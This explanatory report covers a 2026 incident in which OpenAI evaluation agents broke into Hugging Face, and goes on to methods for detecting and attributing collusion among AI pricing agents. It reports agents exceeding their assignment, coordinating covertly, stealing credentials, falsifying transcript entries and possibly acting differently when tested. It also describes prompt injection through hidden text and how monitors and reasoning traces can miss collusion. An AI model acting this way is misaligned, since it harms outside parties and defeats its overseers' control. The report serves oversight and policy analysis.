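Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with the help of its own AI monitoring. It then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. The attack ended two days after Hugging Face detected it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. On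 13 July, Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents and asked Modal, a cloud company, to remove them from a customer's rented machine that the agents had been using as a base.

The attack had already weakened by then. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 7,677 reconstructed actions on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. The defenders did not cause all of this decline, because many of the runs had ended. At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why. They suspect that some outside process killed the runs, since the agents had not mentioned that their budgets were about to expire. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so this was presumably luck. The remaining agents still copied private source code from Hugging Face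 early on 13 July.

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. OpenAI had not yet connected the breach with its agents. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's own network, where agents were still extending their access. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and similar secrets.

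OpenAI therefore started the shutdown before it knew what its agents had done to Hugging Face. The following day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them, and that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. The companies made the connection only when they shared what each had found.

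| Date in 2026 | Event | Days until OpenAI began stopping the runs |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | First message between agents | 68 |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees the message board | 54 |
| 27 June | Alert; staff let the evaluation continue | 22 |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents control the server | 14 |
| 8 July | Agents build a new board | 11 |
| 11 July | Attack on Hugging Face begins | 8 |
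| 13 July | Hugging Face locks the agents out | 6 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach | 3 |
| 19 July | Another alert; OpenAI begins stopping the runs | 0 |

The 68 days make OpenAI look slower than it was, because few people would shut down a training run over one request for a missing file. The 22 days from the June alert are a fairer measure, since the responders knew about the board by then. For Hugging Face, the relevant figure is the 8 days from the start of the attack, by which time it was 6 days too late to help.

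After the runs were stopped, OpenAI still had to shut down other work involving that family of research models. It had shut down all such work it knew of by 23 July, and on 25 July it ended all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. It then found another, little-used version from the same family, which it shut down on 29 July. Finding and stopping all the models took OpenAI ten days, even though it owned them. It now expects staff to pause suspicious activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. By its own estimate, its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

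### What police and government agencies did

By 16 July, Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement agencies. According to a Reuters story carried in Calcalistech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, the agencies included the FBI, which Hugging Face called before OpenAI shared its findings with the company. The exact date of the call is not public. Reuters could not establish whether the FBI opened a formal investigation, and the bureau declined to comment. Hugging Face did not yet know which model was behind the attack, so law enforcement would first have had to find out whom to order to stop.

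OpenAI's report lists the outsiders who helped with its response, including lawyers and the security company CrowdStrike. The list includes no police force or government agency, though OpenAI may still have informed one. Neither company's account mentions an order from any authority to stop anything. Hugging Face protected its own machines and OpenAI ended its own runs, each on its own initiative, and they had finished the urgent work before any authority is known to have acted. The incident therefore provides no evidence about whether an authority could have forced a stop.

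It was unclear afterwards whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Government interest grew later. According to Fortune (2026), the Trump administration talked with the leading laboratories in early August about a framework under which they would submit new models for review 30 days before release. The administration chose not to publish the framework. A review tied to release would probably have missed the main model in this attack, because OpenAI never intended to release it. On 9 September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer his questions. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* quotes his charge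 that OpenAI knew of "rogue behavior and let the evaluations continue anyway". Such an inquiry can establish who knew what, but this one began almost two months after the attack ended.

### Unauthorised, unlawful and harmful

The attack was unauthorised. OpenAI had told the agents to break into a practice target through one weakness and warned them that any other route would fail the task. Hugging Face had not given permission either, and the agents' written reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. OpenAI does train its models to work together, but through a tool it provides for that purpose.

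It is harder to say who, if anyone, broke the law. Breaking into someone else's computers is a crime in the United States under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Schneier (2026) asks why nobody is charging OpenAI, and compares the incident to the Morris worm, another experiment that got out of control. Robert Morris, a student, released the worm onto the early internet in 1988. A court upheld his conviction because he had intended to enter other people's computers, even if he had not intended the damage. OpenAI meant to keep its agents inside a closed environment, so a similar case against it would be harder to prove. The agents may have done something the law forbids without any person having the intent that a conviction requires.

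The incident did limited harm. Agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing machines and downloaded four private code repositories, and the company had to rebuild machines and replace credentials. According to the company's technical timeline, which Schneier quotes, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, all apparently connected with the tests. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models. The same agents could have done far more damage if they had expected to find their clues in a hospital's network.

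These three standards would have justified a stop at different times. OpenAI could have acted on the first message on 12 May, because it had not authorised the agents to communicate that way. An authority that needed a suspected offence might have had grounds a day later, when an agent used somebody else's leaked Hugging Face credential. An authority that waited for serious harm to an outsider, which began only on 11 July, would have had about two days to act before Hugging Face itself ended the attack.

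### How far to trust the record

Most of the evidence about OpenAI's response comes from OpenAI. The company invited Wijk and colleagues in, agreed with them on seven questions and chose the period they would examine, 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the records they read dated from 7 July or later, and the terms excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its safeguards. Their work is therefore good evidence of what the agents did during the attack, but it cannot confirm the late-May sighting, the decision of 27 June or the events of 19 and 20 July. OpenAI's account of these is probably true, because the company had little reason to invent facts that embarrass it, but it may have left others out. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report omits the exact instructions it gave the agents.

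The researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They could not query the main model or search the company's systems directly, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They state that, apart from the redactions they marked, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They accepted no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They acknowledge that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. Hawley has criticised the redactions and the lack of access to the main model.

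Another weakness is that the researchers left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, because people could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days. They did not catch it lying, but they cannot rule out that it misled them. The agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small tests.

In September, an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found signs that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site from 13 May. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that this appeared to go beyond what OpenAI had described, although nobody found evidence of a breach at that time. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the 13 May event and had told Hugging Face about the new findings. It has acknowledged some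 other incidents only after third parties reported them, so the list of known early warnings may still be incomplete.

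## Detecting collusion from outside the system

OpenAI missed several warnings about its agents even though it owned the machines they ran on. A competition authority or police force starts with far less information. It can see prices, bids and complaints, but it has to get almost everything else from companies, including the agents' messages, written reasoning and activity logs. Sometimes a company or an employee comes forward, and some laws require developers to report certain incidents.

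### What prices and bids can show

Many prices are public, so an authority can check them for signs of collusion without asking permission. Economists use statistical tests called screens to pick out suspicious markets. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) suggest looking for prices that move together, bids that reinforce each other, and supposedly independent firms that respond alike to changes in supply or demand. Lee and Park add prices that stay above the competitive level and higher profit margins where fewer firms share a market. The CMA already screens for algorithmic collusion and is developing AI tools to find rigged bids for public contracts.

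An authority that does not know a seller's costs may be unable to tell whether a high price results from collusion or ordinary competition. In the two-shop simulation described earlier, where each unit costs $1, a price of $1.925 means perfect collusion. But under the same demand formula, $1.925 would be the competitive price if each unit cost about $1.53. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) found in experiments that a regulator who knew very little about a seller's costs could fail to notice prices above the competitive level.

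That paper refines a method of auditing pricing software from the data it collects. The auditor calculates how much more a seller would have earned if, every time it charged a certain price, it had charged a different one. Economists call this shortfall regret. In the simulation, a shop that keeps to the fully collusive price has a regret of about $7.42 per round, the amount it could have gained by undercutting its rival. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) proposes requiring pricing algorithms to reduce their regret towards zero, which would lead to competitive prices without forcing firms to hand over their source code. The rule would not require proof of intent, but it would probably also catch software that is merely bad at pricing, and the auditor would still need a reasonable estimate of costs.

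### A price screen, step by step

Joseph Harrington, an economist at the Wharton School, has developed a test for a more specific suspicion, that competing firms agreed to let the same outside company's software set their prices. Economic Policy's *Protecting consumers from AI-powered collusion* summarises the two patterns that such an agreement would produce. Firms that use the software charge more on average than firms that do not, and the software's prices rise as more firms adopt it. An authority could look for both patterns among petrol stations as follows:

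1. Group the stations into local markets, so that each group competes for the same drivers, and collect their prices over several years.
2. Obtain the software company's customer list, with the date on which each station started using the product.
3. Compare users with non-users in the same market, allowing for differences such as a motorway location or a well-known brand.
4. Check whether the users' prices rise when more of their neighbours sign up, allowing for changes in the wholesale price of fuel.
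5. If both patterns appear, look for innocent explanations, and then demand the contracts, the messages and the software's settings.

Some invented prices for markets with four stations show what a suspicious result would look like.

| Stations using the software | Average price charged by users | Average price charged by the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| 2 of 4 | $1.54 | $1.51 |
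| 3 of 4 | $1.60 | $1.53 |
| 4 of 4 | $1.68 | No others left |

As with the German petrol stations, software that only predicted demand would be unlikely to produce this pattern. The non-users also raise their prices a little in this example, because they face less competition from the users.

It is hard to identify which stations use the pricing software, and the German study had to do so without a customer list. Once every station has signed up, an authority can no longer compare stations that use the software with those that don't, but it can still compare prices before and after they adopted it.

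Even a clear result does not prove an agreement. Stations may have bought the software separately, and their programs may then have learned to avoid undercutting each other, which is usually lawful. Economic Policy therefore presents the test as evidence to combine with other evidence when proving a breach of Article 101. Price evidence may carry more weight in California, where a recent law protects plaintiffs who allege collusion without direct evidence of a conspiracy, according to *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*.

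### Reading the algorithm or testing its behaviour

In an earlier paper, *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Harrington (2018) argued that software that learns to collude without any human agreement does not violate section 1 of the Sherman Act, and he proposed a way to make such collusion unlawful. An authority would then need to show what the software does. Harrington suggested that investigators could examine the code, or feed data into the program and watch what prices it sets, but he left open how practical either method would be. Both are possible because software can be inspected and rerun, whereas nobody can rerun a manager's decision with a different rival price.

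Reading the code works well if a programmer wrote down a rule, such as "match every price cut for ten days". It works much less well for a language model, whose weights are billions of unlabelled numbers. Researchers have trained probes, which are small programs that look for signs of collusion in the numbers a model computes while it works. Their reported accuracy is high, but *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) warns that some test designs inflate it. For example, if researchers score a group of agents after it has voted, the data already contain the result of the vote. A probe might also detect an instruction to collude instead of the decision to follow it, so the paper compares colluding agents with agents that received the same instruction and refused.

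The same paper tested agents that had learned a collusive goal in training, so there was no instruction to collude that a probe could recognise. The probes still detected them, even in messages written before the agents said anything suspicious in public. This is encouraging, but an outside authority could use a probe only if it had access to the model's internal workings. For a private model, it would need the developer's cooperation or a power to compel it.

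Testing behaviour requires less access. In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) consider an authority that can freeze a firm's pricing program, so that it no longer learns, and then query it. In their simplest market, two shops each choose a low, middle or high price, giving nine pairs. The auditor records what both programs would charge next after each pair.

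In the competitive example, all nine pairs of prices lead straight to both shops charging the low price. In the collusive example, both shops keep charging the high price once they have reached it. Seven of the other eight pairs lead first to the low price and then back to the high one. This temporary drop to the low price is the punishment that makes undercutting unprofitable. An auditor can recognise it without knowing the shops' costs, their customers' demand or even which price is the competitive one.

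Eschenbaum and Meylahn then examined 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs that could choose among fifteen prices. Three measures of this pattern correlated with how collusive the profits were, with absolute values between 0.57 and 0.67, where 1 would be a perfect match. The measures are good enough to help an authority choose which firms to investigate, but treating them as proof of collusion would produce many mistakes.

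The measures also miss programs that respond to a price cut by charging the low price forever. In the simplest market, 28 of the 101 possible stable outcomes looked competitive, but 27 of those contained a hidden collusive strategy of this kind. Collusion broke down when programs that had not trained together competed against each other, so an authority that tested one firm's program against a stand-in might wrongly clear it.

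Language models are harder to test because their prices depend on their instructions and the software around them. A model may also recognise the test, a danger the certification paper compares to the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, when cars met emissions limits only under test conditions. The paper proposes testing agents against both collusive and competitive opponents, keeping the tests secret and changing them frequently, and judging each agent by the prices and profits it achieves. A certificate would apply to fixed instructions and lapse if the firm changed them or retrained the model.

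Reid and colleagues suggest telling an agent in some runs that it is being evaluated and in others that nobody is watching. If the agent behaves differently, then at the least its test results are unreliable. Lee and Park suggest showing agents invented moves by a competitor to see whether their stated reasoning still matches what they do. The two caution that this requires more computing power and could fail if the agent notices the test.

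### Whether written reasoning is good evidence

An agent based on a reasoning model usually writes out its thoughts before it acts. The certification paper argues that an authority cannot rely on this text, known as a reasoning trace, as if it were a written record of a manager's private deliberations. The paper supports this argument with an experiment on its small DeepSeek-R1 agents.

The researchers looked for moments in earlier games after which the agents' expected profits rose or fell sharply. They calculated how the model's internal numbers differed between the two kinds of moment, then added or subtracted that difference while the model was writing. This raised or lowered collusion without changing the agents' instructions. The agents captured about 1% of the extra profit available from perfect collusion at one setting and 78% at another. Yet when a language model read the traces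 and judged whether the agents were colluding, its average estimate stayed between 32% and 34%. The researchers repeated this with a panel of seven models, and none tracked the change in behaviour.

The experiment shows that traces can look much the same while prices rise from competitive levels almost to cartel levels. Ordinary traces may still contain useful evidence, because the researchers had altered the model internally, which could make its words match its actions less closely than in normal use. The paper also reports that explicitly telling agents to collude had a significant effect on what they wrote.

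Other experiments suggest that agents' written reasoning can influence the prices they set. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reviews the work of Fish and colleagues, who planted worries about a price war in their agents' reasoning and found that prices then rose significantly. With the same method, they linked thoughts about undercutting to lower prices. The written reasoning may still leave out other influences on price.

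Lee and Park's results fall between these positions. Anyone who read the traces of their most collusive model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could have identified the coordination. GPT-5 also kept prices above the competitive level, but the researchers think its accurate reasoning would make it a low priority for an audit. Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, also priced slightly above that level but never used cooperative language. The researchers conclude that price audits should remain the main basis for oversight.

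Reid and colleagues recommend monitoring both agents' reasoning and their conduct in the market. They imagine an online marketplace in which sellers' agents learn that rivals match price cuts and often follow price rises. If the agents' reasoning traces show this logic, the sellers must inform the marketplace and withdraw the agents. If the traces don't show it, the marketplace can still detect the matching price rises and suspend the agents automatically. The example illustrates the approach but doesn't test it, and it ignores the problem that prices also rise together when costs increase. But the two methods fail for different reasons, so an authority that uses both should find some cases it would miss with either one alone.

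### Messages, logs and the companies that hold them

If two rival firms' agents emailed each other about raising prices together, investigators would have direct evidence of an agreement, which prices alone cannot provide. But agents can conceal what they tell each other, so an innocent-looking transcript does not rule out an agreement. Reid and colleagues warn firms against training agents to avoid triggering a message monitor, because this could teach the agents to coordinate in less visible ways.

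The firms that hold the messages also have little reason to look for collusion. A firm wants to know when an agent damages its systems, but it usually profits when its pricing agents collude, at its customers' expense. Reid and colleagues therefore want the rules of a shared marketplace to require every seller to monitor its agents and pass on the results. This could work on a platform that can exclude sellers who refuse, but it would help less when agents deal with each other across the open internet, where no single body sets the rules.

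An operator's logs can show what agents did and when, and may record each instruction, request to a tool and reply. A cloud company can usually tell which customer rented a machine and when it was running, but can seldom tell from this what the agent was trying to achieve. Evidence may also be split between companies, as it was after the Hugging Face attack, or lost when somebody replaces a server.

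METR has asked AI companies to keep systematic records of serious incidents and to let independent researchers lead or review the investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants those researchers to be able to read complete transcripts, interview staff, run the models, and search their training data. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and some of the agents had tried to hide what they had done.

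METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. To stop agents while they are still colluding, an authority would have to act on those basic facts.

### Leniency and whistleblowers

Authorities that investigate human cartels rely heavily on insiders. A leniency programme reduces or cancels the penalties for a cartel member that confesses and helps the investigation. The CMA has extended its programme to firms that exchanged sensitive information through a shared algorithm. It also offers up to £250,000 to people who report illegal cartels, including those that use algorithms. Firms have a strong reason to confess, because fines can reach 10% of annual turnover and individuals can face criminal conviction.

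An insider can explain what a contract was really for, or hand over messages that no screen would find, but only if they know about the collusion. If two pricing agents learn to keep prices high without being told to, their owners may notice only that profits are good. Even an engineer who works out the reason might have no illegal cartel to report. Leniency and rewards are therefore most useful when people arranged the collusion, or discovered it and let it continue.

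### Why most alarms could be false

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms if collusion is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an authority monitors 10,000 groups of agents and that 1% of them, or 100 groups, are colluding. Its test catches 90% of the colluding groups and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It therefore flags 90 colluding groups and 495 innocent ones. The probability that a flagged group is colluding is

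90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%.

About 85% of the flagged groups are innocent, even though the test sounds reliable. That share depends on how common collusion is. If 10% of the groups were colluding, the same test would flag 900 guilty groups and 450 innocent ones, so about 33% of the flagged groups would be innocent.

A second test can reduce the number of innocent groups flagged. Suppose the authority also examines the flagged groups' reasoning traces, using a test that has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently of the first. This test would flag 81 of the 90 colluding groups and about 25 of the 495 innocent ones, so about 77% of the groups flagged by both tests would be colluding. However, the authority would now miss 19 colluding groups instead of 10. If it instead ran both tests on every group and suspected any group that either test flagged, it would catch 99 of the 100 colluding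 groups, but only about 9% of its suspects would be colluding.

Real tests are unlikely to be fully independent. A sudden rise in costs could make innocent firms raise their prices together and lead their agents to write about avoiding a price war. The error rates may also come from laboratory tests with the kinds of flaws that *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* describes. If the true false alarm rate in the first example were 10% instead of 5%, only about 8% of flagged groups would be colluding. At these levels, an alarm is a good reason to request records but weak evidence that a particular group is guilty.

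### Mandatory reports and how late they can arrive

When incidents must be reported, the authority does not have to find them itself. The main rules for AI developers set different reporting deadlines and take effect at different times.

| Rule | Deadline for reporting | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days in general, 10 after a death, 2 after serious disruption of critical infrastructure | High-risk rules apply from December 2027 |
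| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; an accompanying voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US bill by Lieu and Moran | 15 days | Proposed |

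The US bill's 15-day deadline would match California's general deadline but be five times as long as New York's. The difference hardly matters for a price cartel that lasts for years. But the attack on Hugging Face ended within three days, and in a case like that, even New York's deadline could mean that the authority gets involved only after the agents have finished.

These duties would also miss many kinds of collusion. The EU Act defines a serious incident mainly by death or harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. California's definition mostly covers death, injury, catastrophic risks, and models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. If two shops' agents colluded to keep prices high, that would probably not trigger a report under either law. A break-in that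 injures nobody might not trigger one in California.

Another weakness is that the European, Californian and New York deadlines depend on what the developer knows rather than when the incident happened, so a developer that overlooks an incident for two months can still report it on time. A strict deadline may even give a careless company a reason not to look closely for incidents, unless the law also requires it to monitor its agents.

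An authority may have to wait months to learn of an intrusion by AI agents. On 18 June 2026, AI agents intruded into a portal of Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme mainly for older people, but the government did not hear of it until 10 September, 84 days later. A 15-day reporting deadline counted from the intrusion would have expired on 3 July. A report by then would have warned the government of unauthorised access by AI agents about a week before the attack on Hugging Face.

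## Attributing collusion to a system and to a responsible party

An authority that finds signs of collusion must still decide whom to address. It may need to know which instance acted, which model that instance ran, who operated it, and who is liable for it. Evidence that establishes one of these facts often does not establish the next.

Suppose an online marketplace's records show that one session raised a seller's prices a minute after every message from a rival's agent. The session identifies the instance, but the marketplace sees only internet requests, which rarely reveal which model produced them. Even if the phrasing suggests a popular open-weight model, thousands of people may be running it. A cloud company's billing records might then identify the operator, such as a small consultancy that set up the agent for the seller. It would still be unclear whether the consultancy, the seller,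 the model's developer or nobody is responsible for the prices.

Similarly, Hugging Face locked out the agents that attacked it a week before it learned whose they were, and liability is still in dispute. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company endangered the public by testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

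An authority can sometimes tell whose agent ran a particular command without knowing which agent it was, as when all of the roughly 700 agents that might have run it were OpenAI's.

### Copies, borrowed accounts and joint results

An operator can easily copy an agent, change it slightly or restart it under a new name, so an agent's identity is less stable than a human suspect's. Idowu and colleagues give the example of a developer that responds to a penalty on "Model A" by releasing "Model A.1", which has 1% of its parameters shifted and a clean reputation. No accepted standard specifies how much a model must change before it counts as a different one. The model may also be the wrong thing to track, since a different model can use the harness's record to continue the same plan.

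Accounts are also an unreliable guide to which system acted or who is responsible. If a firm gives ten agents the same password, they appear to a website as one user. Stolen credentials or a hijacked machine can lead investigators to an innocent party. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used a machine that one of Modal's customers had rented, so the billing records would have pointed to that customer.

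Outsiders can also influence an agent without access to its account. *Agentic AI* (Prompers, Ford and colleagues, 2026) describes competitors hiding instructions in material that each other's agents read, for instance in tiny white text on a white background, to make the agents raise prices on a set date. An affected shop's logs would show its own agent raising the price, although the instruction came from a rival.

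Sometimes investigators know every agent involved and still cannot say which one caused the result. A natural test is to ask what would have happened without a given agent. Suppose three shops' agents keep prices high, earning the shops an extra $30 a day in total, and the high price collapses if any one agent drops out. The test attributes the full $30 to each agent, for a total of $90. In an attack by 700 agents, the test may attribute nothing to any of them, because the other 699 would have succeeded anyway.

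Economists address this problem with the Shapley value, which averages what each agent adds when the agents join one at a time, in every possible order. In the shop example, only the last agent to join adds anything, and each is last in a third of the orders, so each receives $10. But an investigator would have to know what every possible subset of the agents would have achieved, and the number of subsets grows from 8 for three agents to more than a billion for 30. Idowu and colleagues add that it is extremely hard to determine which of an agent's weights or training episodes produced a collusive outcome. They worry that penalties without clear attribution would be arbitrary or unfair to the firms that deployed the agents.

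Cartel law mostly avoids this problem because a firm breaks the law by taking part, however much of the price rise it caused. The authority has to show that the firm took part, which depends more on what people and companies did than on the model's weights.

### Identifiers, registries, customer checks and logs

Some tools for identifying agents are already in use. The Model Context Protocol standardises how agents connect to tools and data, the Agent2Agent Protocol standardises how they communicate with each other, and products such as Microsoft's Entra Agent ID let a company give its agents their own identities. With these, a website can check that an agent is the one it claims to be and has permission to log in. Blycha and colleagues point out that these checks do not establish who is legally responsible for the agent, or whether the party that gave it permission had the authority to do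 so.

They propose a registry to fill this gap. Each AI system would have an entry tied to at least one identified person or company, businesses would deal only with registered agents, and revoking an agent's authority would act as a "legal kill switch". They list the lack of empirical testing as an open question and participants outside the framework as a limit. A registry would work best for firms that want to do business openly. Agents like those in the Hugging Face attack would not have registered before breaking in, though a rule admitting only registered agents might have made some of their stolen access less useful.

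Cloud companies already know something about their customers because they bill them. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, but it had not finalized the rule when President Biden left office a year later. An authority could use such checks to find out who rented a machine, but it would learn less about a reseller's customers and nothing about someone who runs a model on their own hardware.

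Logs that nobody can secretly rewrite are technically straightforward to build. Each entry includes a short fingerprint computed from the entry's content and the previous fingerprint. Changing an old entry would change every later fingerprint, so an auditor who had kept a recent one would notice. Web browsers rely on similar public logs to catch false website certificates. The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, but ordinary retail pricing does not count as high-risk.

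Such a log protects entries only after they are written, so it would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from making false entries in their transcripts. But a copy kept outside the company would have preserved the messages that disappeared when OpenAI replaced the server in July.

### A firm answers for its agents

An AI system is not a legal person. It has no assets to pay a fine, and a court cannot hold it in contempt, so an order has to name a company or an individual. Blycha and colleagues cite Moffatt v Air Canada, a 2024 Canadian case in which the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

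The simplest way to hold a company responsible for what its AI agent does is to treat the agent as one of its tools. The European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, quoted by Prompers and colleagues, compare an algorithm to an employee or consultant working under a firm's direction or control, and conclude that the firm is liable even if algorithms informed its actions. In Britain, the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says a business is responsible for an agent's actions in the same way as for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. That guidance covers the treatment of customers, not cartels, but Alex Stratakis, a competition lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *CMA examines agentic AI and algorithmic collusion*, thinks businesses "may likewise be ultimately responsible" under competition law. On collusion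 itself, the CMA has so far told firms to make sure they understand the technology behind their commercial decisions.

In March 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission and Department of Justice took a similar position, telling a court that hotel companies "cannot use algorithms to evade antitrust laws" (Jain and Kiran, 2025, *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*).

These statements settle whose conduct it is, but an authority still has to show an agreement or concerted practice.

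### Agency, negligence and the supplier as hub

The law of agency deals with people who act on someone else's behalf, and it becomes important when a shop rents its pricing agent from another company. In the EU case VM Remonts, decided in 2016, three Latvian companies had bid for the same contract. Someone working for an outside contractor had used the prices in one bid to write the other two. A company answers for what its own staff do in its name even if its managers know nothing about it, but Pinsent Masons notes that the Court of Justice did not extend this rule to independent service providers. According to the passage that Sanchez-Graells, a legal scholar, quotes from the judgment, a company is liable for such a provider's acts only if at least one of these conditions holds:

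- the provider was in fact acting under the company's direction or control;
- the company knew of the anti-competitive aims and intended to contribute to them;
- the company could reasonably have foreseen the anti-competitive acts and was prepared to accept the risk.

A shop that sets its agent's goals and price limits and can overrule it looks much like an employer, while one that accepts whatever prices the vendor's service sends looks more like the customer of an independent contractor. A firm may therefore face more liability for supervising its agent closely than for leaving everything to the vendor, unless the authority can show that the firm foresaw the danger.

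Negligence requires only a failure to take reasonable care, not an agreement or intent. Blycha and colleagues argue that unpredictable agents do not excuse their operators, because liability depends on whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not exactly how it would happen. Prompers and colleagues expect enforcers to look at whether a company could have predicted or prevented its algorithm's collusion. But cartel prohibitions do not currently punish carelessness alone. Mexico's competition authority is considering an exception to this for software providers. According to Baker McKenzie's *Global antitrust enforcement priorities*, it takes the view that they may be liable for failing to prevent collusion even without proven intent.

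A supplier that several competitors share can also become the hub of a cartel by passing information between firms that never speak to each other. The Commission's guidelines, as summarised by Van Bael & Bellis (2023), treat a shared pricing tool as a possible unlawful exchange of information if it uses competitors' sensitive data. Independent use of a tool that relies on public data is in principle lawful. In March 2026, the CMA opened an investigation into hotel chains that allegedly shared sensitive information through a tool run by CoStar. According to TLT's *CMA focus on AI and competition law*, CoStar is also under investigation. Brazil's competition authority dropped a case about airlines' pricing algorithms in 2019 for lack of evidence of an explicit agreement, but in 2024 it settled with a developer of pricing software for the fuel market.

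### Two precedents: Topkins and Eturas

David Topkins, an executive at an online poster seller, was easy to connect to his software. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former E-Commerce Executive Charged with Price Fixing*, he and his co-conspirators agreed to fix the prices of certain posters on Amazon from as early as September 2013, then adopted pricing algorithms and wrote code to carry out the agreement. In 2015, he agreed to plead guilty and pay a $20,000 fine. Trod, a British retailer, later pleaded guilty in the same investigation, and the CMA fined it £163,371 for its part in the British case, as Bristows reports.

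In the Topkins case, people made the agreement before any program changed a price. Prosecutors did not have to prove anything about the software's intent, and they could charge both a person and a company. The case is therefore a strong precedent for agents that carry out an agreement between people, but a weak one for agents that collude on their own.

In the Lithuanian case Eturas, some travel agencies might not have known that their shared booking system restricted discounts. EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas* reproduces the judgment. In August 2009, the director of the company that ran the system emailed at least one agency to ask whether the maximum online discount should be lowered. Two days later, at 12:20, the system's administrator sent at least two agencies a message through its internal mailbox, saying that discounts above 3% would be reduced to 3% from 14:00. Agencies could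 still offer larger discounts, but had to take extra technical steps to do so. The competition authority found that 30 agencies and the system's owner had broken the law, and gave immunity to the agency that reported the scheme.

The Court of Justice required proof against the agencies in two steps. The authority first had to show that an agency knew about the message. A national court could not assume this knowledge merely because the administrator had sent the message, but could infer it from other consistent evidence, and the agency could reply that it had never opened the message. Once the authority had shown knowledge, the court could presume that the agency had joined in, unless the agency showed that it had objected to the administrator, reported the scheme or consistently given larger discounts. The cap in the software was not enough by itself to prove that an agency had taken part.

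The Lithuanian court then upheld liability only for the agencies that knew of the restriction and did not oppose it (Lawrance and Linsner, 2017, *Eturas*). Some agencies had admitted knowing, so the court did not have to decide how much circumstantial evidence would have been enough.

The judgment did not have to decide whether an agency knows about a message if its AI agent opens it and adjusts the discounts without any employee seeing it. The agency knew if the agent is like an employee, but not if it is like a mail filter. The comparison with employees favours the authority, but the employees in earlier cases were people who could understand what they were joining.

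### Three retailers, one vendor

Suppose three retailers sell the same coffee machine online. Each rents a pricing agent from the same vendor and tells it to maximise profit. Within two months, the price rises from $100 to $115 at all three shops, although the wholesale price has not changed. Nobody at the retailers or the vendor wanted this or noticed it.

An authority would probably learn little from the agents' instructions. In a small experiment, Jain and Kiran had two agents based on Google's Gemini decide how much of two products to make. When the instructions emphasised efficiency, the agents divided the products between them after two rounds. When the instructions told them to dominate the competition, they took five rounds to specialise even partially. Specialising can also be a sensible way to produce goods, so the result does not prove collusion, but it shows that harmless instructions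 can lead competitors to divide a market.

Everything depends on how the agents reached $115.

| What investigators find | Position in the EU | Position in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent reacted only to public prices | Probably no breach by anyone | Probably no breach of the Sherman Act |
| The vendor pooled the retailers' confidential data, as its contracts said it would | A good case against the vendor and the retailers | An arguable case, with disagreement between courts |
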